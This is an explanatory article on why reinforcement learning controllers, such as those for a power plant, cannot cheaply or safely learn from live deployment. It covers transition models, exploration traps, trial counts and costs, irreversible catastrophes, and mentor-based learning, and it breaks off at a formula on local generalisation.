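# Why sequential decision-making systems often cannot learn safely or cheaply from real-world deployment

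## What a transition model is and why its data must come from acting

A sequential decision-making system is a computer system whose actions change the situation in which it must next act. Examples include programs that drive cars, balance electricity grids, plan wildfire fighting or restock warehouses. A spam filter is not such a system, because how it classifies one message does not affect which message arrives next.

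To choose an action, a sequential decision-making system usually needs an estimate of what each action will lead to. Engineers can supply a first version, but it will be wrong in places. The most direct way to correct it is to let the system try actions with uncertain effects in deployment, on real equipment and with real people. That can be slow and expensive, and it can hurt people. The problem arises from the kind of data the estimate needs, and researchers disagree about how well each of several proposed solutions works.

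### A power plant as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of these problems is the Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains it with a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The plant should deliver power cheaply, avoid outages, and generate little surplus, because surplus stored in batteries slowly drains away.

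A Markov decision process has four parts. The states are the plant's possible situations, each defined by the current price of power (low, normal or high), the demand from each neighbourhood, and whether the plant is meeting that demand. The actions are raising or lowering the price and disconnecting any set of neighbourhoods. The reward function R(s, a) scores action a in state s, with lower scores for interruptions, prices above the cost of generation, and stored surplus. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For the plant, this describes how demand changes when the price changes. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

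A policy is the rule that fixes which action the system takes in each state. The best policy picks, in every state, the action with the largest value of

R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states, V(s′) is the total reward the system can expect from s′ onwards, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The first term is what the action earns at once. The second is the worth of the places it may lead to, and T sits inside it. So whenever the plant's software compares a price rise with a disconnection, the answer depends on T.

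Nobody knows T exactly, so engineers write down their best guess or estimate it from data. The result is the transition model. Nashed and colleagues think the most important assumption in the approach, and the most fallible, is that this model is close enough to reality.

Small errors in a transition model can cause large errors in the value it predicts for a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a bound on this effect, known as the simulation lemma. Suppose that for every state and action the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, and that no single reward exceeds R_max. Then the policy's predicted value differs from its real value by at most γεR_max / (2(1 − γ)²), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 49.5, when the most that any policy could earn is 100.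 This is a worst case, and the actual difference will usually be smaller. The squared term arises because the model predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one, so errors accumulate. The bound also depends on the largest error over all states and actions, including those nobody has tried.

### Estimating the model by counting

When states and actions are few, estimating the transition model is simple arithmetic. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the system took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times that s′ came next. The estimate is

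T̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

If the plant has raised the price on 40 overloaded evenings, and demand fell below capacity on 28 of them, the estimated probability that a price rise works is 28/40, or 0.7. With more trials, the estimate approaches the true probability.

For an action the plant has never taken, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so there is no estimate. Software still needs a number, so programmers put in a placeholder. Luo and colleagues set out a convention in which every next state counts as equally likely and the untried action gets the lowest possible reward, which tends to keep the system away from it. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, instead credits an action with the highest possible reward until the system has tried it a fixed number of times, so the planning software favours it. Neither placeholder is evidence about the plant. R-MAX eventually replaces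 its placeholders with counts, but to do that here the system would have to try 2,048 actions in each state, since there are 1,024 sets of the ten neighbourhoods to disconnect (counting the empty one) and two price moves. All but two of those actions black somebody out.

Large systems have far too many states for a table of counts, so engineers train a neural network on the same records of state, action and next state. The network will produce a prediction for an untried action by extrapolating from similar actions, but the prediction may be wrong. A second version of the simulation lemma in the same survey measures the model's error only on the data collected, which is more realistic but adds a term to the bound. That term grows with the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data, so a network trained on cautious operation offers little assurance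 about bold operation.

An exploratory action is one that a system takes at least partly to learn its effect, and not because it looks best. Exploitation means acting on the best current estimate. Any system that learns while it works has to divide its time between the two, and exploitation alone can go wrong in a way that is easy to miss.

### A price rise that never gets its trial

In an invented example, a smaller plant can supply 1,000 kW to four neighbourhoods. On hot evenings each draws 275 kW, so total demand exceeds supply by 100 kW. The controller (the software that runs the policy) can either disconnect one neighbourhood for the evening, which reduces the reward by 10, or raise the price, which reduces it by 2. If demand then drops below 1,000 kW, nothing more happens. Otherwise, the controller must also disconnect a neighbourhood, bringing the total penalty to 12.

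If a price rise works with probability p, raising the price costs 2 + 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 10 when p is above 0.2. If the true value of p is 0.7, a price rise costs 5 on average, half as much as a disconnection.

But suppose the engineers had no data and guessed that households hardly react to prices. They entered p = 0.1 and weighted the guess as if it came from ten past evenings with one success. With those figures, a price rise costs 11 and a disconnection 10, so the controller disconnects on every hot evening. Each disconnection adds an observation of what happens after disconnections, which the model already predicted correctly, but no data on price rises. After a thousand hot evenings, the plant's total cost is 10,000, when about 5,000 was achievable. Yet nothing in its records contradicts the model, and all thousand decisions were optimal according to that model.

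Two successful price rises would have broken the pattern by raising the estimate to 3/12, or 0.25. By the model's figures, each attempt would have cost only 1 more than a disconnection. The extra cost is small because a failed price rise ends in an orderly disconnection. If a failure instead tripped the network and blacked out the city, the same two trials would be much harder to justify, though the controller would need them just as much.

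An error in the other direction does get corrected. If the model has p at 0.9 and the truth is 0.1, the controller raises the price, demand stays high, and the estimate falls over successive evenings, though customers pay the higher price in the meantime. Planning software is prone to this kind of mistake because it selects the action the model rates highest, and an overrated action is more likely to rank first. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes such exploitation of model errors as typical of systems that plan with a learned model, and as substantially harmful to their performance.

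Economists have studied the first trap since the 1970s, using a shop's price in place of the plant's. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example in which a seller offers a price x, between 0.5 and 1.5, to one customer at a time. The chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. The two lines cross at x = 1, where both give a chance of one half, so a sale or refusal at that price gives no evidence about which line is true. Suppose the seller always charges the price that looks best for the next customer. If the seller comes to put a probability of two-thirds on the second line, that price is exactly 1, and the probability never changes again. The best price is actually about 0.78 if the first line is true and about 1.33 if the second is. By staying at 1, the seller indefinitely loses roughly 8 per cent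 of expected revenue in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

Harrison and colleagues recount Rothschild's 1974 result that even a seller who follows the best possible policy, accounting for the value of experiments, may never learn the true demand. The seller in that analysis discounts future profits, and at some point one more experiment costs more than the knowledge is worth.

Some systems avoid the trap without deliberate exploration. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) tests an agent that bids for advertising clicks for an online retailer, and finds that acting on the current best estimate works well as long as those actions keep producing informative data. The retailer's bids switch on and off with the stock and the time of the season, so clicks keep coming in. Once the plan stops bidding, the agent stops learning about clicks, because a bid of zero brings in none. The plant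 that only ever disconnects neighbourhoods is in the same position. In the pricing problem, Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified policies lose no more than a fixed amount in expectation, compared with a seller who knew the true demand from the start, however many customers arrive. A shop can accept that loss because its failed experiments cost it only some sales.

Electricity suppliers have difficulty estimating how much customers respond to a price change. In *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026) study utilities that change prices for short periods to reduce peak load. Households react only slightly to these changes, many other things affect their consumption, and utilities have few records of price changes together with what customers did next. Published studies disagree about the size of the effect. The design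 that Cavraro and colleagues propose can work with a wrong estimate, because the utility keeps measuring total power and adjusts the price according to how far the load is from its ceiling, which partly corrects for the model's error. They tested this in numerical simulations. Using it would still change real customers' bills, and they note that badly designed price signals can push many households to shift their consumption at the same moment and destabilise the system.

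### Why records gathered by others help prediction more

By contrast, a predictive system estimates something about the world and leaves the action to somebody else. For example, a program might forecast tomorrow's demand at today's prices. Its developers can take ten years of meter readings from another company, train the program on the first nine, and check its forecasts against the tenth. Nashed and colleagues point out that, given suitable data, evaluating such a system takes only a computer that can run it.

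Those ten years of readings may be worthless for predicting the effect of a price rise. If the company charged a flat price throughout, the records are complete, but N(s, a) for a price rise is zero. If the company did vary its prices, the records can still mislead. Operators tend to raise prices on the hottest evenings, when demand is high anyway, so unless the state includes the temperature, high prices will go with high demand in the counts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, sees this as a divide between two research cultures. Economists mostly work with data that other people's choices produced, and spend much of their effort separating the effect of a choice from the reasons behind it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from the observed results of actions, have traditionally had a simulator in which they could try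 anything, millions of times, at almost no cost. A system that runs a real plant also has to learn a policy, but the data it has were produced by other people's choices.

A spam filter's training set stays useful when its developers change the filter, but a new policy takes the plant into different states, for which there may be few old records. Typical reinforcement learning algorithms therefore collect new data each time the policy changes, as Luo and colleagues explain.

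Predictive and sequential systems differ here in degree. A bank that predicts whether applicants will repay sees the outcome only for those it lends to, so its data have a gap much like the plant's. Nashed and colleagues grant that some harms of predictive systems also appear only in use. They also credit sequential systems with an advantage, because the plant observes the reward soon after each action, whereas a deployed predictor generally gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. But the plant observes only the result of the action it took, not the result of the one it passed over.

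### Improving the model and finding out about harm

People want data from deployment for two purposes. One is to improve the transition model, which requires the controller to try both price rises and disconnections in enough different states. The other is to find out whether the system harms anyone. This can require no exploratory actions, only running the policy in the real world and observing what happens to the people it affects.

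A perfect transition model would not settle the second question. The plant's state records whether a neighbourhood's demand is met. It has no entry for a resident whose medical equipment runs on mains power. The controller could predict every megawatt correctly and go on cutting off that resident's street, and no quantity of further counts would bring the problem to light, because the counts only cover what the designers put into the state. (Whether such harm falls more on some neighbourhoods than on others is a separate and larger question.)

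Nashed and colleagues write that using data from real deployments to improve a system is possible but "often very costly and occasionally unsafe". They use stronger words for deployment as a way to understand harmful outcomes, calling it the only systematic way to do so but "expensive, time-consuming, and often unsafe". The shift from "occasionally" to "often" makes sense, since deployment reveals harm only when harm occurs. They add that many researchers use simulation instead, but that many types of failure, especially ethical ones, may occur in the real world without appearing in simulation.

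These are the considered judgements of three researchers surveying two fields, who give no measurements of cost or accident rates. They knew of no rigorous empirical research on the harms that deployed sequential systems produce. Their claim applies where a trial can cut off someone's electricity or damage equipment, and where the system needs many such trials before its counts are reliable. It does not imply that learning in deployment always fails or is usually dangerous. A retailer's bidding agent, for example, can experiment all day and lose only a little money.

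Researchers who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some would move the trial and error into simulators or learn what they can from records of past operation. Others, working on safe reinforcement learning, let the system explore the real plant within predefined limits on danger and cost. Researchers concerned about mistakes that no later action can repair would have the system ask a human before it does something unfamiliar. Some engineers would still let the system learn in deployment, in small steps, with operators ready to take over. In practice, these approaches are often combined. The sharpest disagreements are about whether anyone can specify the safety limits in advance and which failures won't show up in a simulator.

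## What live exploration costs in trials, time and money

When a controller learns by trying actions on a real plant, the number of trials it needs depends on how precise its estimates must be. By the standard statistical calculation, that number is more than most plants can supply.

### How many trials one probability takes

Take the probability p that a price rise brings demand below capacity. After n independent trials, the estimate p̂ is the share that succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the estimate is off by t or more:

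P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Estimating a probability p to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence means setting t = 0.05 and requiring the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 trials. The inequality holds for every possible p, so it is somewhat pessimistic. The usual normal approximation gives about 385 trials in the worst case.

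Now suppose the plant has 300 state-action pairs, each with one unknown probability, and the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, or 35,040 decisions a year.

| Precision wanted | Trials | Time at one trial every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One probability to within 0.05 | 738 | 8 days |
| 300 probabilities, each to within 0.05 | 221,400 | 6.3 years |
| The same, with 95% confidence that all 300 are right at once | 563,700 | 16 years |
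| 300 probabilities, each to within 0.005 | 22.1 million | 630 years |

The third row is included because 95 per cent confidence in each estimate separately still leaves up to 15 of the 300 wrong on average. The fourth row shows that a margin ten times finer takes a hundred times as many trials. For actions with two possible outcomes, this finer margin corresponds to the total model error of 0.01 at which the simulation lemma still allowed a value error of 49.5 out of 100.

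These times are underestimates, because they were calculated as if the plant were always in whichever state needs another trial. If overloaded hot evenings come 40 times a year, 738 trials of a price rise on such evenings take more than 18 years. A problem with 300 pairs is also small, since the plant with ten neighbourhoods had 2,048 possible actions in each state.

However, a controller rarely needs to know every probability to within 0.05. In the example with four neighbourhoods, a price rise beats a disconnection whenever p is above 0.2, and the true value was 0.7. An estimate within 0.5 of the truth is therefore enough to pick the right action, and by the same formula that takes eight trials. If p were 0.25, the controller would need the full 738 trials to be sure that p was above 0.2. But a price rise would then have an average cost of 9.5, against 10 for a disconnection, so choosing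 wrongly would add only 0.5. More generally, when two actions are hard to tell apart because their average costs are close, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

That reply works for outcomes common enough to affect an average within a few trials, but not for a disaster that happens once in a hundred thousand decisions.

### Failures too rare to count

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean trials, an observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or 8.6 years at one trial every 15 minutes. At that pace, a rate of 1 in 100,000 still means a failure about every three years, which is a lenient standard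 if the failure is a city-wide blackout.

A single failure during testing raises the requirement to roughly 474,000 trials. Learning increases the number further, because each time the controller changes its policy, failure-free trials under the old policy become weaker evidence about the new one. Strictly, the count has to start again after each change.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known use of this formula. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths.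 At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They also noted that the task gets harder as the cars get better, because there are fewer failures to count.

Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet has more than 4,000 cars and added 50 million of those miles in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). At that pace, it would cover the missing 3.7 million miles in about a week.

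But RAND counts deaths regardless of blame, and a Waymo car has been involved in a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an article on the news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to give figures for fatal crashes alone.

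More common failures take fewer miles to measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. The driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind reported to the police and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

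Waymo did cover the RAND distance, but only by running a commercial service that was already carrying passengers. It describes the mileage as retrospective validation and bases its judgement of readiness on other methods. It also had thousands of copies of the same system collecting miles in parallel, which isn't possible for a system that controls a city's only electricity grid.

### The price of one power cut

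Trials also cost money. Energy economists put a price on a power cut with the value of lost load, which is what an undelivered unit of electricity costs the customers who did not get it. The value varies with the country, the kind of customer, and the length and timing of the cut. For illustration, assume 10 dollars per kilowatt-hour. If the controller disconnects one 275 kW neighbourhood for three hours to see what happens, the customers lose

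275 kW × 3 h × $10 per kWh = $8,250

Repeating this 738 times to estimate one probability in one state costs them about 6.1 million dollars. The totals are proportional to the value of lost load.

At the same prices, trying the milder action looks cheap. If a disconnection costs 8,250 dollars, each of the two price rises needed to free the controller from its trap appeared to cost only 825 dollars more, while staying in the trap cost 4,125 dollars every hot evening. Anyone who knew these figures would advise the operator to explore.

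A small chance of a much worse outcome reverses the advice. If a failed trial tripped the network and caused a 12-hour blackout in a city that draws 500 MW, the loss would be 60 million dollars at the assumed value. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a blackout adds 60,000 dollars to the expected cost of every trial, far more than the trap costs in an evening. To rule out that chance by experiment, the operator would need about 3,000 trials without a blackout, and each trial would carry the risk of causing one.

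A value of lost load also averages the loss to a resident whose medical equipment stops with the losses to thousands of households whose televisions stop. A power cut can cause harm that no later payment or action can undo.

### Nine obstacles, and what they do to learning algorithms

Researchers at Google and DeepMind drew up a broader list of reasons why reinforcement learning had spread slowly outside simulators. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, named nine:

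- learning on the live system from few samples
- long or unknown delays in sensors, equipment or rewards
- states and actions with many dimensions
- safety limits that the system must never, or almost never, break
- a state that the system sees only in part, or an environment that changes
- rewards that are vague or combine several goals
- decisions that must come quickly enough for the equipment
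- learning from fixed logs of another controller
- operators who want to understand the policy

Several features of live systems make each trial slower or less informative. Some systems take a step only once an hour, others once in several months. At one step a month, 738 trials would take more than 61 years. Often only one copy of the system exists, so engineers cannot run a thousand in parallel as they do with simulators. A live system also has no separate training environment, so its exploratory actions, in the words of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, "do not come for free". It has to perform acceptably while it learns, which keeps it close to familiar behaviour. This caution makes each trial less expensive, but the data usually cover little of what the system needs to know.

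In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the obstacles in four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes (complete attempts) on each task.

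The study also measured regret, the total reward an algorithm lost before it settled down, compared with the best final policy. Regret was expressed in episodes' worth of good performance. DMPO's regret was almost ten times that of D4PG, so the choice of algorithm alone can change the reward lost during learning by about that much.

The next experiment added most of the other difficulties at once, each mild enough that an algorithm could handle it almost perfectly when it was the only one. Actions took effect three steps late, observations arrived three steps late, sensors were noisy and occasionally stuck or silent, and the bodies varied slightly from one episode to the next. On a scale with a maximum of about 1,000, D4PG's average score fell from 860 to 482 on the cart and pole, from 983 to 514 on the two-legged walker, and from 999 to 788 on the four-legged one. On the humanoid it fell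 from 934 to 103, and to about 1 when the difficulties were medium instead of mild.

These were general-purpose algorithms with no special provision for delays or broken sensors, and the combined test left out safety limits and conflicting goals. The scores therefore do not predict how well a purpose-built controller would perform today. They show that difficulties that seem harmless individually can ruin performance when combined, and that training time estimated in a simulator without these difficulties may be far too low for the real system.

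*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main obstacles that systems dealing with people still face. The system cannot interact much with the real environment or a faithful simulator of it, and the environment changes enough between deployments that engineers have to update the algorithm.

A phone app that learns when to send health prompts can lose users by experimenting. If it sends too many badly timed messages, the user deletes it and the app stops receiving that person's data. Such apps have shown promise in recent clinical trials, but people differ, and phones, sensors and habits all change within a few years. These changes make it even harder to collect enough relevant data. A plant that needs 6.3 years to learn how households respond to prices will end up with estimates that partly describe how households behaved six years earlier,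 before some of them bought electric cars.

### Needing fewer trials

The figure of 221,400 trials assumes that a trial in one state provides no information about any other, which no engineer would assume in practice. If households respond to a price rise at 30 degrees much as they do at 31, a trial at either temperature improves both estimates. Some trials are also far more useful than others.

The shopkeeper example in Harrison and colleagues' work shows how large that difference can be. At a price of 1, the shopkeeper could not tell the two possible demand lines apart, however many customers came. At 1.5, the chance of a sale is 0.05 on the first line and 0.35 on the second. Suppose the shopkeeper offers that price to 20 customers and concludes that the first line is true if three or fewer buy, and the second otherwise. The conclusion will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever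 line is true. Estimating each chance separately to within 0.05 would take 738 customers per price.

Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. They ask which single additional observation, anywhere among the states and actions, would most improve the solution of the task. The computer proceeds as follows:

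1. It fits a Gaussian process to the data so far. This is a statistical model in which similar states and actions have similar effects, and every prediction comes with a margin of uncertainty.
2. It draws several complete transition models that are all consistent with the data.
3. It plans in each of them and records the path of states that the best plan would follow.
4. It scores candidate state-action pairs by how much they would reveal about that best path, observes what happens at the highest-scoring pair, adds the result to the data and starts again.

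The score is

H[s′ | s, a, D] − average of H[s′ | s, a, D, τ]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, D is the data so far, τ is one of the recorded best paths, and the average runs over those paths. The first term is how unsure the model is about the result of action a in state s. The second is how unsure it would remain if it knew the best path. A pair scores highly only if its result is uncertain and also bears on where a good policy would go. In the plant, the method would spend no trials on disconnecting neighbourhoods on a mild night if no sensible policy ever does so.

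The table gives the median number of observations each method needed to match a planner that had the true transition function. A model-free method learns a policy without a transition model.

| Simulated task | Choosing informative pairs | Same model, following its current best plan | Planning with neural networks | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 16 | 46 | 5,200 | 6,000 |
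| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 91 | 161 | 1,625 | 18,000 |
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 251 | 751 | 700 | 13,000 |
| Holding plasma pressure in a fusion reactor | 96 | 36 | 300 | 6,000 |

Mehta and colleagues summarise the savings as 5 to 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods and 1,000 to 100,000 times less than model-free ones. Their medians show smaller savings, with model-free methods needing about 50 to 3,600 times as much data on the tasks they solved. On the plasma task, simply following the current best plan beat choosing informative pairs. On the pendulum, most of the saving came from the Gaussian process, which cut the data needed from 5,200 points to 46, while the choice of pairs cut it from 46 to 16.

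Even so, a few hundred well-chosen observations were enough to solve these tasks, whose continuous states would require an enormous number of entries in a table of counts. Choosing observations for their relevance to the task helps explain why. Another version chose pairs wherever the model was most uncertain, regardless of the task. On the robot arm, its predictions at random points ended up better than those of the task-directed version, but it never learned to control the arm. The task-directed model was more accurate only at the points the planner used.

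The method assumes that the reward function is known and that the algorithm can query the result of any action in any state, in any order. These assumptions are reasonable for a slow simulator, where saving queries matters. In fusion research, for example, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour. A live plant can't be queried this way, because its operators can't create an overloaded hot evening in January to test an action. For problems with finitely many states, Mehta and colleagues cite results in which the sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states if the learner can query freely, but with the square of that number if it must collect data as it moves from state to state.

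Exploration can need few observations even without free querying. In *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022) called free querying "highly restrictive" and dropped it. Their newer method plans a sequence of actions from the present state so that the states it visits are jointly as informative as possible, discounting observations that would repeat each other. It needed 21 observations on the pendulum and 251 on the robot arm, the same as the older method needed with free querying in that comparison. On a harder plasma task with ten state variables, it needed 201, while every other method with the same kind of model failed to solve the task within 500. Mehta and colleagues report that their method uses half as much data as strong competing exploration methods and a two-hundredth as much as model-free methods.

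The new method requires a lot of computing and works only where a Gaussian process describes the system well. The paper leaves a trial on a real fusion reactor to future work. A power network that runs normally up to a threshold and then trips is hard to capture with any model built on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects.

More important for a live plant, both methods reduce the number of trials but count every trial equally, however much damage it could do. When the newer method explores, it picks actions for the information they will provide, and it has no rule against dangerous ones. That is sensible in a simulator, where a crashed pendulum does no damage. On the grid, the most informative next action might be the price rise that risks the 60-million-dollar blackout. Choosing trials well also does not by itself reduce the 300,000 trials without a failure needed to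 show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000. To reduce that number, engineers would have to understand how the failure happens well enough to predict its frequency from milder events.

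## Mistakes that cannot be undone and the case for asking a human

Suppose a controller has a 0.9999 probability of avoiding disaster at each decision. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the average loss is only 0.0001 per decision. But the probability of getting through 10,000 decisions without a disaster is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. At one decision every 15 minutes, 10,000 decisions take 104 days. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk per decision would have to be about one in a million.

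Learning theory mostly works with averages. Its standard goal is for regret per step to shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows, where regret is a learner's total shortfall against any chosen reference policy. A learner can meet that goal and still be almost certain to fail. For example, if its chance of disaster at each step is 1/√T, its average loss tends to zero as T grows. But when T = 10,000, that chance is 1 in 100 per step, and the probability of surviving the whole run is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

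Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. They score each step by the probability of avoiding one, then multiply the scores to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the entire run. They want total regret on this measure to go to zero, not just average regret.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a system must make an irreversible choice between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the system has observed distinguishes them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, a wrong choice loses T − 1 reward over T steps. For any rule the system uses, there is a way to assign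 the two actions to Heaven and Hell so that it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2. Its expected regret is then at least (T − 1)/2, so its average regret per step does not shrink toward zero as T grows.

Neither of the usual assumptions about the value of an untried action helps. R-MAX assumes the value is high, so the system takes one of the two actions blindly. A system that assumes the value is low sticks to a familiar third action, if there is one, and so avoids Hell but never reaches Heaven.

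Something is usually known about a real action before anyone tries it. An engineer has physical reasons to expect that disconnecting one street will do less harm than tripping the whole network, even if nobody has tried either. But that knowledge doesn't come from the controller's own trials, and the earlier example shows that something must be added to them. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier research by what it adds.

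Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable. Researchers may reset the system to its starting state after each attempt, or assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious form of this assumption is to judge the system only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, a system trapped in a terrible state by an earlier mistake is performing perfectly if no available action would do better. Kosoy (2019) concludes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most learning methods with theoretical guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Both assumptions suit a simulator because it can be reset, unlike a real city.

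In a smaller body of work, the system starts with prior knowledge, such as the exact safety limits or a policy already known to be safe. Much of safe reinforcement learning relies on such knowledge. The remaining option is outside help, usually from a mentor (a human or other trusted supervisor the system can ask what to do).

### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines a less ambitious goal called asymptotic optimality. An agent, meaning a system that learns and acts, is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best obtainable from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the strong form, the gap between the two goes to zero, and in the weak form, the gap's average over time does. The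 standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

Suppose the agent overloads a power line for an hour 100 times and then never does so again. Now consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 101st overload, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is absurd but computable. The agent never causes the 101st overload, so its observations can never distinguish the two environments. In the second, it would miss out on the maximum reward forever and so would not approach the best obtainable, which contradicts the guarantee. An agent with the guarantee must therefore repeat every computable course of action without end, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those courses has at least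 a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, repeating it forever reduces the chance of survival to zero.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. If one did, the agent might already be receiving almost all the reward the imaginary environment could offer, and would have no reason to make another attempt. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where the assumption fails.

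Here, "incapacitated" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring about its own destruction with any fixed chance of success. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world. On many plants, a controller that could not cause a blackout by any sequence of actions would have very little left to control. But the condition is sometimes less bad than the word suggests. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program can't destroy itself either. Engineers also wire hard limits into plants to make particular disasters inaccessible.

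The theorem is less useful as a guide to practice because it requires success in every computable environment. No operator needs a controller that would do well in a world where the 101st overload brings an enormous reward. An agent that gives such worlds a small probability can stop exploring, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 but may switch permanently to giving 1 at some unknown time, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that it never will. Trying the uncertain action once early on is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, and another trial would lower the expected reward.

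Such an agent may never find the better action, like Rothschild's seller who stops experimenting with prices. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop experimenting. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor lets an agent learn about actions without the risk of choosing them blindly. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to its mentor. It keeps one set of weighted hypotheses about the environment and another about how the mentor behaves, and it calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its current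 beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

In a simulated test, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square also had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random, so it was a poor guide to reward. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on 6.7 per cent of steps. At that rate, a plant controller would call its operator about six times a day.

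The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and enter a trap.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that asking a mentor "what would you do?" can be safer than asking "may I do this?". An operator may be unable to recognise that a complicated sequence of switching actions is dangerous, and so fail to veto it, but would probably never carry it out because it is complicated and unfamiliar. If the mentor can reliably spot danger, a veto is better because it interferes less.

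### When one answer covers a similar case

A real plant never returns to exactly the same state, so a mentor's answer is useful only if it applies to states the system hasn't asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the condition they need local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

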